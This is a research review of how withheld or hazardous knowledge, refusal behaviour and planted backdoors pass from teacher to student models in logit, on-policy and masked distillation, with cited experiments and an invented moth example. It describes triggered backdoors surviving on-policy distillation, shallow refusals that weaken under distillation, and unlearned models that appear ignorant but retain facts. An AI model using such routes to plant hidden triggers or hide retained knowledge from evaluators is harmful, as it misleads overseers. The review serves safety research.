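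Du, Li and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which compares the internals of models before and after post-training. They gave each model pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied hidden states from the true statement into the false one, one position at a time, and mapped where this changed the model's verdict. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998, but the direction in the hidden states associated with refusing did change. The test used simple facts that no model would refuse to discuss, so it shows only that post-training in general leaves stored facts where they were.

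### One fact in a question and in a sentence

Suppose the moth teacher has learned to refuse questions about Velmora caterpillars. The table gives invented probabilities for the same fact in two contexts.

| Context | Next token | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply to "Which plant do Velmora caterpillars eat?" | "I", as in "I can't help with that" | 2% | 99% |
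| | "fennel" | 90% | 0.5% |
| Plain sentence, "Velmora caterpillars eat" | "leaves" | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| | "fennel" | 25.9% | 24.0% |

A developer who collects the teacher's reply to the question gets a refusal, but one who has the teacher score the plain sentence gets a target in which "fennel" is still 18 times as probable as any other plant, down from 20 times before refusal training. That training changed the reply because it rewarded the model for declining to answer the question. The plain sentence contains no question, and "I can't help with that" would be a very odd way to continue it.

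A chat model can distinguish these contexts partly by format. Conversations contain special markers that show where the assistant's turn begins, and web pages in a pre-training corpus don't. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness is concentrated at those markers and much weaker at the words the model writes.

Post-training can still change probabilities on plain text for other reasons. Du and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models overconfident. If post-training multiplied all the moth teacher's logits by 1.5, the probability of "fennel" would fall from 25.9% to 18.1%, but "fennel" would then be 90 times as probable as any other plant. A developer who distils during pre-training may use a teacher that has had no refusal training.

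### How far into a reply refusal training reaches

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the pre-trained models they were built from. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from another model, then measured the KL divergence between the chat and pre-trained models' probabilities at every token of the answer. For both Llama 2 and the first Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that.

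The opening words accounted for much of the models' safety. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pre-trained model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when the researchers started its reply with a refusal. Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever writes the later parts of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to change them.

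Those models are old, and newer training methods suppress harmful content later into a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose refusals had been removed, to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Presenting the examples in stages from easy to hard suppressed harmful content well past the first few tokens, where the standard method had a much weaker effect. It also lowered the rate of harmful replies to unfamiliar kinds of request by 13.6 percentage points.

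Both groups measured a model's probabilities only after a harmful request. Neither measured how much refusal training changes them on an encyclopedia article or a textbook, which are the probabilities a student would receive. The change is probably smaller there, because refusal training uses conversations. But a method that suppresses hazardous content deep into an answer might also suppress it when the model predicts a textbook's text, and nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

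### Models that say they don't know

Research on unlearning suggests that a model's probabilities can reveal knowledge that its most probable answers don't show. Unlearned models are usually tested only on their most probable answer to each question. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) looked at the whole range of answers instead. They tested, among others, a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Judged by its most probable answers, it had forgotten everything. But for 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance that its next answer would be correct was above 10%. The true chances may be lower.

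Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, extended this to three collections of material for unlearning, including TOFU and WMDP. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

S_j is the score of answer j, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak. A model that leaks completely in 1% of its answers, and not at all in the rest, has a leak@64 of 47%. Leakage rose sharply with k for almost all the unlearning methods. The exception was the researchers' own method, which leaked almost nothing on TOFU even after 128 answers.

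A measure that scores a model on the most revealing of its many answers also counts lucky guesses. One question asked for the new number of a bus route in Poland, and a model retrained without the relevant news articles still gave the right number in one of 64 attempts. Evaluators therefore need to compare an unlearned model with one that never had the material.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, and one of the methods they tested closely resembles refusal training. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model the invented personal details of 400 people, then trained it to reply "I don't know" when asked about some of them. The table shows its average error on those details, where 0 means perfect recall and 1 means complete forgetting.

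| Detail | Error in the model's replies | Error when judged from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The model had learned to decline but still retained nearly all the birth years. A model trained on the same data without those details stayed near chance on both tests. Methods that directly lower the probability of the forgotten answers also left traces. After one such method, the model wrote nonsense when asked for a postcode, but its probabilities still revealed about 97% of the postcodes. The sets were small, with 20 people for birth years and 5 for postcodes, though a second model gave similar results.

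A developer can use probabilities to check whether a teacher lacks a fact or merely withholds it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) turns each possible answer into a yes-or-no question and measures the model's uncertainty as

H = −P(yes) log P(yes) − P(no) log P(no)

with the two probabilities rescaled to add up to one. If the moth teacher gives "yes" 95% when the question is whether the caterpillars eat fennel, H is 0.20. A teacher that had never read about the moth should be close to 50%, where H reaches its maximum of 0.69. The test includes wrong answers as well, because training a model on false answers can cover up a fact without removing it.

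### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have distilled a refusing teacher's logits on hazard-filtered text and then tested the student for the withheld knowledge. The nearest result involves models that process both images and text. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a student learns to say it doesn't know something by matching the probabilities of a teacher that is told in its prompt that the answer is unknown. If the student's text already contains part of the forgotten answer, the teacher tends to complete it anyway, so matching its unaltered probabilities would teach the student the words that another part of the training removes.

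A direct test would add a copy of the knowledgeable teacher, given refusal training, to the matched pair described earlier. If the copy's student scored about as well on the withheld facts as the original's student, and better than the control student, refusal training would have given no protection. The copy should receive only refusal training, since full post-training would change its probabilities in other ways.

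### When the text never comes near the fact

There is a good argument that little would leak in such a test, whether or not the teacher refuses. If the filter removes every passage where the fact would come next, the teacher never has to predict the fact, and its probabilities on the remaining text may barely depend on it.

The argument is stronger for procedures than for single facts. Suppose a harmless document says "To dye the cloth purple, add salt", and the teacher gives "fennel" a probability of 10% after "add" because it has learned the recipe for Velmora purple. The student receives that 10%. But the document continues with "salt", so the teacher next predicts what follows "salt", and the student never receives its probabilities for the rest of the recipe, such as "ash" after "fennel", the amount and the time in the vat. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, once a model has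 written the first token of a forgotten answer, the remaining tokens become far more probable. Much of a teacher's detailed knowledge may therefore appear only in contexts that already contain the beginning of the answer, and filtering removes most of those.

Two things weaken the argument. First, filters miss some documents they should remove, and they keep passages that come close to a fact without stating it, like the plain sentence about caterpillars. Second, some knowledge seems to pass through text that has nothing to do with it, as in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues and by Dubiński and colleagues, though the models in both were closely related.

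Short facts could therefore still reach the student when the filter leaves much of a subject in the text, and a teacher's refusals would do little to stop them. Refusals would matter more when the teacher scores conversations, because its refusal training then affects the probabilities it assigns at the start of a reply.

### Whether the student inherits the refusals

Hazard-filtered text contains few harmful requests, so the teacher rarely has reason to refuse and the student sees few refusals to learn from. The student could therefore learn some of the teacher's knowledge but almost none of its tendency to refuse.

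Students trained on text are often less cautious than their teachers. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a student only on a medical model's harmless answers. The student gave unsafe replies to 86% of test prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher. Anthropic also warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models distilled from Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but it gives no measurements.

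A student that already refuses harmful requests can also become less likely to refuse them while learning from a teacher that refuses. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested this with logit distillation on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half the training loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from the answers in the dataset. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests. The last column gives the results for training on the same answers without a teacher.

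| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher weakened the students' refusals as much as distillation did, so the teacher's probabilities probably didn't cause the damage, though they didn't prevent it either. Only the Llama student did clearly worse with a teacher. The researchers conclude that the student's format matters most, but their results for Gemma suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters more. Compliance rose by 35 points when both models processed the text in chat format, and by about 3 points or less in every other combination. *Response-Based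 Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* cites a separate study in which distilling from logits weakened safety 50% more than distilling from text.

The refusals a student does learn may be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of a distilled model's reasoning determined whether the model would refuse. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that distillation may partly explain the distilled model's behavior, because a student can copy the form of the teacher's deliberation without its function.

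Caution can still pass to a student. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, a hidden refusal rule reached the student through the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions. In *Imprinting* (2026), students trained on ordinary tasks took on their teacher's attitude to risk. A student of a harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option, while a student of a harm-accepting one accepted a risk to people. Training aimed at refusals can be selective. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student became safer without refusing them. A developer who wants a cautious student can therefore add harmful requests and refusals to the student's training, though this would leave any leaked knowledge in its weights.

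## What passes when the teacher grades the student's own writing?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. Experiments from 2026 suggest that skills often pass to the student easily. Facts pass slowly under the usual loss, reverse KL, unless the student already gives them appreciable probability, and much faster under forward KL.

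### The training loop

In each round of training, the student writes an answer to a prompt, the teacher computes its probabilities at every position of that answer, and a training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The slightly changed student then writes new answers in the next round. Tang and Yang took their students through 20,000 prompts three times, and the students wrote a new answer to each prompt every time.

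Developers differ in how much of the teacher's prediction they use. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, describe these versions:

| Version | Tokens whose probabilities enter the loss at each position |
|---|---|
| Sampled token | The one the student wrote |
| Top k | The k tokens the student considers most probable, for example 16 |
| Full vocabulary | All of them |

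The sampled-token version uses the least compute and, according to Yang and colleagues, is the most common, but its updates are noisy. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.1% appears in about one draft in a thousand, and the student receives the teacher's probability for it only in those drafts.

In the top-k version, the loss covers only the student's k most likely tokens, not the teacher's. Suppose a student that has never read about the Velmora moth ranks "fennel" fiftieth among the words that could follow "Velmora caterpillars eat". With k = 16, the loss doesn't include the teacher's 25.9% probability for "fennel".

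### What a classifier can read

Text screening can cover only the prompts and the student's drafts, which at first don't contain the withheld fact. A classifier can flag the fact once the student starts to write it, but by then the student has already learned it.

Dropping the flagged drafts should help most in the sampled-token version. There, only a draft that contains "fennel" can specifically raise that word's probability, so a classifier that caught every such draft would remove that signal. In the full-vocabulary version, the student can learn the fact even if none of its drafts contain the word.

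### Lookup tables and trees

To test whether on-policy distillation teaches facts, skill or both, Tang and Yang built a task that separates the two. The facts are entries in random lookup tables. Each table assigns one output digit to each of the 100 pairs of digits. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the pair of first digits, then the pair of second digits, and so on. With one of the tables, 1234 and 5678 give 9025. The prompt names the table without showing it, so the model can answer only from memory. Tang and Yang made 25 tables, taught the student 20 and held back five.

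The skill is keeping track of intermediate results. If ∘ stands for a lookup, a chain has the form ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where each step uses the result just before it. A tree has the form (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), where the model must remember one result while it works out another. The student could solve chains but almost no trees. The multi-step problems in the tests all had seven steps, which the model wrote out one by one.

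The researchers then trained copies of this student as teachers. One learned the five held-back tables, another learned to solve trees with the 20 familiar tables, and a third learned both. All three scored at least 97.8% on what they had learned, and the first two scored close to zero on the skill they had not learned. An unchanged copy of the student served as the control teacher. Each teacher then graded a fresh student's drafts, using reverse KL over the full vocabulary. The researchers repeated this with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

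The tree-solving skill passed to the students. Students of the tree teacher solved 79.10% of trees whose shapes had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, compared with 0.72% for students of the control teacher. Students of the fact teacher answered only 13.12% of single lookups in the held-back tables, compared with 0.03% for the control students. They answered 0.54% of seven-step chains that used only those tables.

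The 13% probably understates how much the students learned, because an answer counted only if all four digits were right. If the errors were spread evenly, a student that got 60% of digits right, compared with 10% by guessing, would score 13% (0.6⁴). In one example the student wrote 0135 where the answer was 8135. For a hazard such as a temperature or a dose, three correct digits out of four might be useless or nearly as useful as all four, depending on which digit is wrong.

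More attempts hardly helped. When the students answered each lookup question 32 times, they got at least one correct answer on 15.74% of the questions. An answer with a 5% probability would appear at least once in 32 attempts about four times in five, so the students gave the right answer a much lower probability than 5% on most questions.

### Who writes the text and which loss

Tang and Yang trained two of the models with every combination of writer and loss to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of who writes the text. The table shows results from three of the four combinations for single lookups in the held-back tables.

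| Writer | Loss | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Student | Forward KL | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 54.05% | 93.00% |

How well the student learned facts depended heavily on the loss and hardly at all on whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. A student can therefore learn facts from a teacher that writes none of the text, as long as the developer uses forward KL.

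When trained on its own drafts, Qwen3-4B learned the skill about equally well with either loss, solving 76.4% of unseen trees with forward KL and 76.8% with reverse KL. Training students on their own drafts instead of the teacher's text did help with skill. In both models and under both losses, those students gave a higher probability to correct solutions to unseen trees.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found a similar pattern when they distilled Llama models on more realistic tasks in medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. With forward KL, average accuracy was between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the text. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, depending on the writer and the learning rate. Students trained on their own text did better on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle under either loss, so the advantage of student-written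 text for skill isn't limited to lookup tables.

Some developers mix the two losses. On Qwen3-4B, a mixture that weights them separately for each token scored highest on both of Tang and Yang's tests, reaching 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on unseen trees. Another mixture, which adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, reached 13.7% on facts, probably because a teacher isn't uncertain about facts it knows.

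Tang and Yang also fine-tuned a teacher on their 809 questions about events of 2026, with the answers, until it got 84.55% right. They then had it grade a student's answers to the same questions with reverse KL. The student scored 11.25% before distillation and 9.64% after. The drop of 13 questions is about one standard error, so the student learned nothing measurable, even though the training prompts asked for the same facts as the test.

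A teacher trained on competition mathematics raised the student's score on 201 unseen problems from 17.41% to 23.88%. The gain is 13 questions, or about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores' errors are independent. This is weak evidence by itself, so the case that skill passes to the student depends mainly on the tree results.

### Why reverse KL barely raises an unlikely token

Training changes a student's logits in proportion to the slope of the loss. For one token x at one position, Piskorz and colleagues derive these slopes:

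forward KL: Q(x) − P(x)

reverse KL: Q(x) [log (Q(x) / P(x)) − KL(Q‖P)]

P is again the teacher's probability and Q the student's. A negative slope means that training raises the token's logit. The reverse-KL slope has Q as a factor, so if the student gives a token a probability near zero, the slope is also near zero, however high the teacher's probability is.

Take a token to which the teacher gives 0.99 and the student 0.001, and treat all other tokens as one. The forward slope is 0.001 − 0.99 = −0.989. The reverse KL is 4.593, so the reverse slope is

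0.001 × (log (0.001 / 0.99) − 4.593) = 0.001 × (−6.898 − 4.593) = −0.0115

Forward KL pulls on the right token about 86 times harder.

Reverse KL heavily penalises a student for missing such a token, although Tang and Yang explain their result by saying that it hardly does. The reverse KL is 4.59, not far below the forward KL of 6.78, because the student puts 99.9% of its probability where the teacher puts 1%. However, a small change to the right token's logit barely lowers the loss.

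The disadvantage depends heavily on where the student starts. In this table the teacher's probability is always 0.99.

| Student's probability | Forward pull | Reverse pull | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.990 | 0.00016 | about 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 0.0115 | 86 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.091 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.890 | 0.611 | 1.5 |

In the moth example, the student already gives "fennel" a 5% probability because it is one of four plausible plants. The forward pull is 0.209 and the reverse pull is 0.093, so reverse KL offers little protection. It is much better at keeping the student from learning a fact it would never guess, such as an unusual name.

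*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) tested this with 64 random codes. The teacher was the same model as the student but had the codes in its prompt. Drawing codes of a fixed length from a larger set of symbols made each symbol less likely under the student. As the set grew, students trained with reverse KL learned fewer codes, while those trained with forward KL still learned nearly all of them. Again, it made little difference whether the teacher or the student wrote the text.

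The formula doesn't fully explain the lookup tables, though. A student that knows nothing about a table might give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, and at that level forward and reverse KL pull it towards the right digit with similar strength. Yet forward KL taught Qwen3-4B five times as many answers as reverse KL did. Perhaps reverse KL first made the student settle on wrong digits, so the right ones became rare and the pull towards them weak. The small gain from 32 attempts fits this explanation.

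### Delay or block

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the gradient explanation directly by giving teachers a specific flaw. When asked to score a list of eight items, the teachers stopped after the seventh about 20% of the time. Before training, their students almost never did. After 42 training steps on the students' own drafts, forward KL had raised the students' rate of stopping early by 13 to 23 percentage points across four model families, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. Using the full vocabulary instead of the sampled token made almost no difference over those 42 steps.

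The researchers then changed the size of the update only at positions where a list could end too soon, 0.6% of the total. When they scaled reverse KL's gradient there up to the size of forward KL's, students acquired the habit in every run with both pairs of models. When they scaled forward KL's gradient down to match reverse KL's, about half as much of the habit passed in one pair and none in the other. In these models, then, the small gradient at this one decision limited how much of the habit reverse KL passed on.

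But this was mostly a delay. With five times as much training, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students acquired the habit from sampled tokens, as did all 5 trained on the full vocabulary. A student showed almost no sign of the habit for more than a hundred steps, then abruptly rose to roughly the teacher's rate. Other model families acquired it less often or not at all, depending on the task. Li and colleagues note that the formula correctly predicts which loss passes the habit on, but not how fast.

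The delay disappeared when the student already had a very slight tendency to stop early. Qwen3 students that already did so in 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps, while a student that did so in 0.05% did not. A starting probability of about 0.1% may therefore be high enough for fast transfer, even though the formula gives reverse KL an 86-fold disadvantage at that level.

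The student could also pick up the habit along with a useful correction. Li and colleagues made a student that often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. The flawed teacher corrected the overrun, but afterwards the student stopped early in 9.0% of its lists. A clean teacher corrected the overrun equally well and passed on almost nothing else. If related facts or habits share weights in the same way, correcting permitted knowledge could also pass on something unwanted.

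As with unlearned models, testing only the most probable answers would have missed much of this. The Qwen3 students that had acquired the habit still wrote almost perfect lists when they always picked the most probable token, and the habit appeared only when the researchers sampled answers at random. A developer who checks for leakage after on-policy distillation should therefore sample many answers to each question and repeat the check as training continues.

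### When facts do pass

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known success in teaching facts this way. They used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for the model to know about. The student and teacher were versions of the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contained the article and a correct answer. The student wrote its own answers without either, and its accuracy on questions about the disasters rose from 0% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and answers reached 80%.

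This seems to contradict Tang and Yang, but the difference may come from the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. Including the answer in the teacher's prompt also helped, as accuracy reached only 75% when the prompt contained just the article.

Reverse KL can teach facts from real documents too. Cho and colleagues trained a Llama student on its own answers to questions about biomedical papers, while the teacher had the paper in its prompt. They gave full marks if the right answer came first in a list of up to five, half marks if it came second, and so on. Without the paper, the student scored 0.151 before training, 0.324 after training with reverse KL, and 0.450 after training with forward KL. The score with the paper in the prompt was 0.748, so reverse KL closed 29% of the gap and forward KL closed 50%.

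Those students had a better chance than the one that learned nothing about 2026. They went through 600 to 1,300 questions about a single paper ten times, so the same facts came up repeatedly in different forms. A biomedical paper also uses terms that appeared in the student's earlier training, and the student may have given many of the right answers some probability from the start. Hazardous science is probably more like a biomedical paper than like a random code.

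Long answers are harder to learn under either loss when the student writes the text. Suppose the withheld code is ABCD and the student writes X as its first letter. The teacher's next predictions all follow X, so the student gets no information about what comes after A. In the experiment with random codes, students trained with forward KL on their own drafts failed once the codes were longer than a few dozen tokens, while students trained on the teacher's text still learned nearly all of them. Li and colleagues saw something similar with a ten-token product code that their teacher had invented. Under forward KL, the student learned to depart from the real codes at that point in the list but never wrote the invented one.

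The obstacle can shrink as training continues. Once the student reliably writes A, the teacher's next prediction shows that B follows, and the student can learn the code in order. This can't happen with a fixed document, because the text after A stays the same however much the student has learned.

### Habits of style and planted behaviour

Whether something passes to the student also depends on how the teacher continues the student's text. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a student that reasoned in English. When the student was trained on its own drafts with reverse KL, it kept writing in English. With every other combination of text source and loss, it switched almost completely to Spanish. A likely reason is that the teacher still gave English continuations a fair probability after half a sentence in English, and reverse KL allowed the student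 to keep producing them.

In the experiment on natural disasters, students picked up incidental habits from the teacher. They sometimes began an answer with words like "Based on the text", although only the teacher's prompt contained a text. Shenfeld and colleagues removed this habit by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss.

A deliberately planted behaviour can pass to the student even under reverse KL. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used teachers that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The students started without this backdoor and trained only on their own writing. When a small share of the training prompts contained the trigger, many students acquired the backdoor while becoming safer on ordinary requests, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

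Longer training made this more likely. In one case the students' behaviour had hardly changed after eight passes through the data, but after sixteen they complied with most of the triggered requests. The flaw usually appeared earlier when the loss covered the 16 most likely tokens than when it covered only the sampled token. Luo and colleagues point out that only tokens covered by the loss get direct feedback, and the first method covers more of them in each draft. They also found that the overlap between the student's and the teacher's likely tokens grew before the behaviour appeared, so a developer who watches only the student's answers would miss this earlier change.

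### Hazards made of facts and hazards made of skill

For a single hazardous fact that the student would never guess, reverse KL on the student's own drafts is probably safer than forward KL for the same amount of training. The training questions in the tests above asked about the facts the student lacked. A developer who screens out such questions would leave fewer places where the teacher's probabilities depend on those facts.

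An earlier stage of distillation, like the one the smaller Qwen3 models went through, can undo this advantage. If that stage raised the probability of a withheld fact from almost zero to 0.1%, on-policy distillation from the same teacher might then make the fact likely. The results on stopping early make this plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it with facts. A developer could check by measuring the probability of withheld answers before and after the on-policy stage.

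A classifier has a better chance of blocking a long procedure than a short one. To learn the twelve-step recipe for Velmora purple from its own drafts, a student would have to write the opening steps before it could learn the later ones from the teacher's probabilities. A classifier that recognised the opening steps could drop those drafts, which would keep the student from learning the rest this way. The student could still learn the steps separately, in answers about rainwater or garden waste.

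Skill is harder to keep out, because the student can gain it without writing anything hazardous or even correct. A classifier that looked for correct hazardous answers would then find nothing. Yang and colleagues distilled a mathematics teacher into a small Qwen3 student using only problems that the teacher had failed to solve. The student's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 13.0% to 26.7%, about the same as with problems the teacher had solved. The student gained almost nothing from another teacher, a larger model without the extra training in mathematics. The student seems to have benefited from the first teacher's way of working, such as where it kept several lines of reasoning open.

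The experiments don't show that a dangerous skill passes in the same way. The students practised the skill itself, on trees or mathematics problems, whereas a developer can leave out prompts that call for planning a dangerous experiment. But Tang and Yang's students also used tables they already knew to solve trees of shapes they had never practised. Similarly, a student that knows permitted biology could get better at combining what it knows by practising on harmless problems.

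## Can probabilities and hidden states be cleaned before the student sees them?

A developer can only partly clean the teacher's probabilities or hidden states before the student sees them. Most alterations either leave traces of the withheld knowledge or destroy useful information along with it. Removing the knowledge from the teacher before distillation has worked better.

Suppose the screened text contains the sentence "Look for Velmora caterpillars on leaves", and only five tokens could follow "on". The table gives the teacher's probabilities and three altered versions of them.

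| Next token | Teacher | "Fennel" masked | Top two kept | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves | 50% | 71.4% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| fennel | 30% | 0% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| dill | 12% | 17.1% | 0% | 17.3% |
| oak | 5% | 7.1% | 0% | 11.2% |
| grass | 3% | 4.3% | 0% | 8.7% |

### Skipping positions

The simplest option is to leave out of the loss any position where the teacher might give something away. The developer makes a list F of words connected with the hazard and skips position t if

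Σ_(i∈F) P(i | c_t) > δ

With "fennel" on the list and a threshold δ of 1%, training would skip the position in the table. The student could still learn from the text itself, where the next word is "leaves". But the rule would also skip many positions in recipes and gardening advice, where predicting "fennel" is harmless.

A looser rule would skip a position only when a listed word is the most probable one, so it would keep the position in the table, where "leaves" is more probable than "fennel". Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning*, tested both rules on image classifiers. The student had to learn every class except one, and a separate network, the generator, made the training images. The table shows the student's accuracy for two network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

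| Treatment | Removed class, AllCNN | Removed class, ResNet18 | Other classes, AllCNN | Other classes, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip images the teacher assigns to the removed class | 65.7% | 48.5% | 85.1% | 81.5% |
| Skip images to which it gives the removed class 1% or more | 0% | 0% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Keep all images, lower the removed class's logit | 0% | 0% | 76.8% | 81.2% |

Under the looser rule, students still recognised about half to two-thirds of the images in the class they weren't supposed to learn. On a set of house numbers, they recognised 90.3%. They learned the class from the smaller probabilities the teacher gave it on other images.

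The strict rule kept the class out, but accuracy on the other classes fell below 60%. Most of that loss came from the generator. It favoured images the student hadn't learned to classify, so it produced more and more of the removed class, which the filter discarded. When Zhang and colleagues trained the generator to avoid the class, accuracy on the others under the strict rule was 84.9% and 80.5%. A developer who distils on a fixed set of documents wouldn't have this problem, and the loss of accuracy would depend mainly on how many positions exceed the threshold.

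Some students with zero accuracy on the removed class had still learned something about it. The ResNet18 students relearned the class in about half the steps needed by a model retrained without it, whether the researchers had skipped images under the strict rule or changed the logits. The AllCNN students needed about as many steps as the retrained model, or more.

### Masking tokens

Masking keeps the position but removes the listed tokens from the teacher's probabilities and rescales the rest to add up to one. In the table, masking "fennel" leaves 70% of the probability, so each remaining figure is divided by 0.7.

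This doesn't change the ratios among the remaining tokens. "Dill" was 2.4 times as probable as "oak" before masking (12% against 5%) and still is afterwards (17.1% against 7.1%). The ratio of any two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

P_i / P_j = exp(z_i − z_j)

The masked token doesn't appear in this formula. Dill is a close relative of fennel, and a teacher that had never read about the moth might well have rated dill below oak, so the student can still learn that the caterpillars live on something like dill.

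If the student sees probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the masked probability may be recoverable from the others. A model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state by a vector for each token. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h_1 and h_2, and the token vectors are (0, 1) for "fennel", (0, 0.6) for "dill" and (0, 0) for "grass". After masking, "dill" is still four times as probable as "grass", so 0.6 h_2 = log 4 and h_2 is about 2.31. "Fennel" must then have been exp(2.31), or about ten, times as probable as "grass", which matches the original 30% and 3%. With a hidden width of 2,560 and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, a teacher would leave enough equations to solve for the hidden state even if the developer masked 10,000 tokens. A student doesn't do this calculation, but training pushes it towards internal states that reproduce the same ratios.

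Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, make the same point about their method for deleting classes from image classifiers. They set the deleted classes' logits to minus infinity before the softmax, which is equivalent to masking and rescaling. But the teacher was trained on the deleted images, so the relative probabilities it gives the other classes still reflect those images. The researchers therefore remove the knowledge by changing weights, resetting those that matter mainly to the deleted data and adjusting those that serve both deleted and retained data. They use the masked teacher only to repair the resulting damage, on retained images.

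They also describe a case in which there is no separate label to mask. If the deleted images are a subclass, such as one breed within the class "dog", they share their label with images that stay. Much hazardous knowledge similarly shares its words with harmless text. The recipe for Velmora purple uses words such as "rainwater", "nine" and "dark", and a developer can't mask those without damaging the student's ordinary English.

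How the developer masks a token also matters. If the developer sets only the teacher's probability to zero, the student learns that the word is impossible, even in a recipe for fennel soup. If the developer instead removes the token from both models' softmax, the distillation loss doesn't depend on it, and the student can learn the word from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues used a method between these two. They lowered the removed class's logit to the smallest value among all the classes and added the difference in equal shares to the other logits, which leaves the ratios among their probabilities unchanged. On the remaining classes, students trained this way did slightly better with AllCNN (76.8% against 76.2%) and moderately better with ResNet18 (81.2% against 77.6%) than students whose teacher gave the removed class exactly zero.

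### Forty-three animal words

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by Tang, Anand and Paulo, reports the most direct test of masking in language models. They created a teacher by fine-tuning a small model, Pythia-160M, on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing that people love bears more than any other animal. A student then continued the openings of ordinary documents, and the teacher scored what it wrote. The researchers screened the openings and continuations for bears and related words. A control student learned from a teacher fine-tuned on documents without animals.

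They then gave the student 50 prompts such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the" and measured its probability for "bear". The student whose teacher had the bear preference gave "bear" a much higher probability than its control did, even though the student's training text had passed the screen.

The researchers then listed the names of ten animals in the singular and plural, with and without capitals and with and without a leading space. Of these spellings, 43 were single tokens, and the researchers removed them from both models' logits before the softmax. When teacher and student came from the same model, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control. When a teacher built on Pythia-160M trained a student built on the larger Pythia-410M, there was almost no transfer.

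The effect that remained in the same-model pair may not come from a hidden signal. The list didn't include every word related to bears, and it missed some spellings of "bear" itself, such as "Bears" without a leading space, because the tokenizer splits them in two. Tokenizers often split the names of pathogens and chemicals into even more pieces. Masking the first piece of such a name would also affect every harmless word that begins with that piece.

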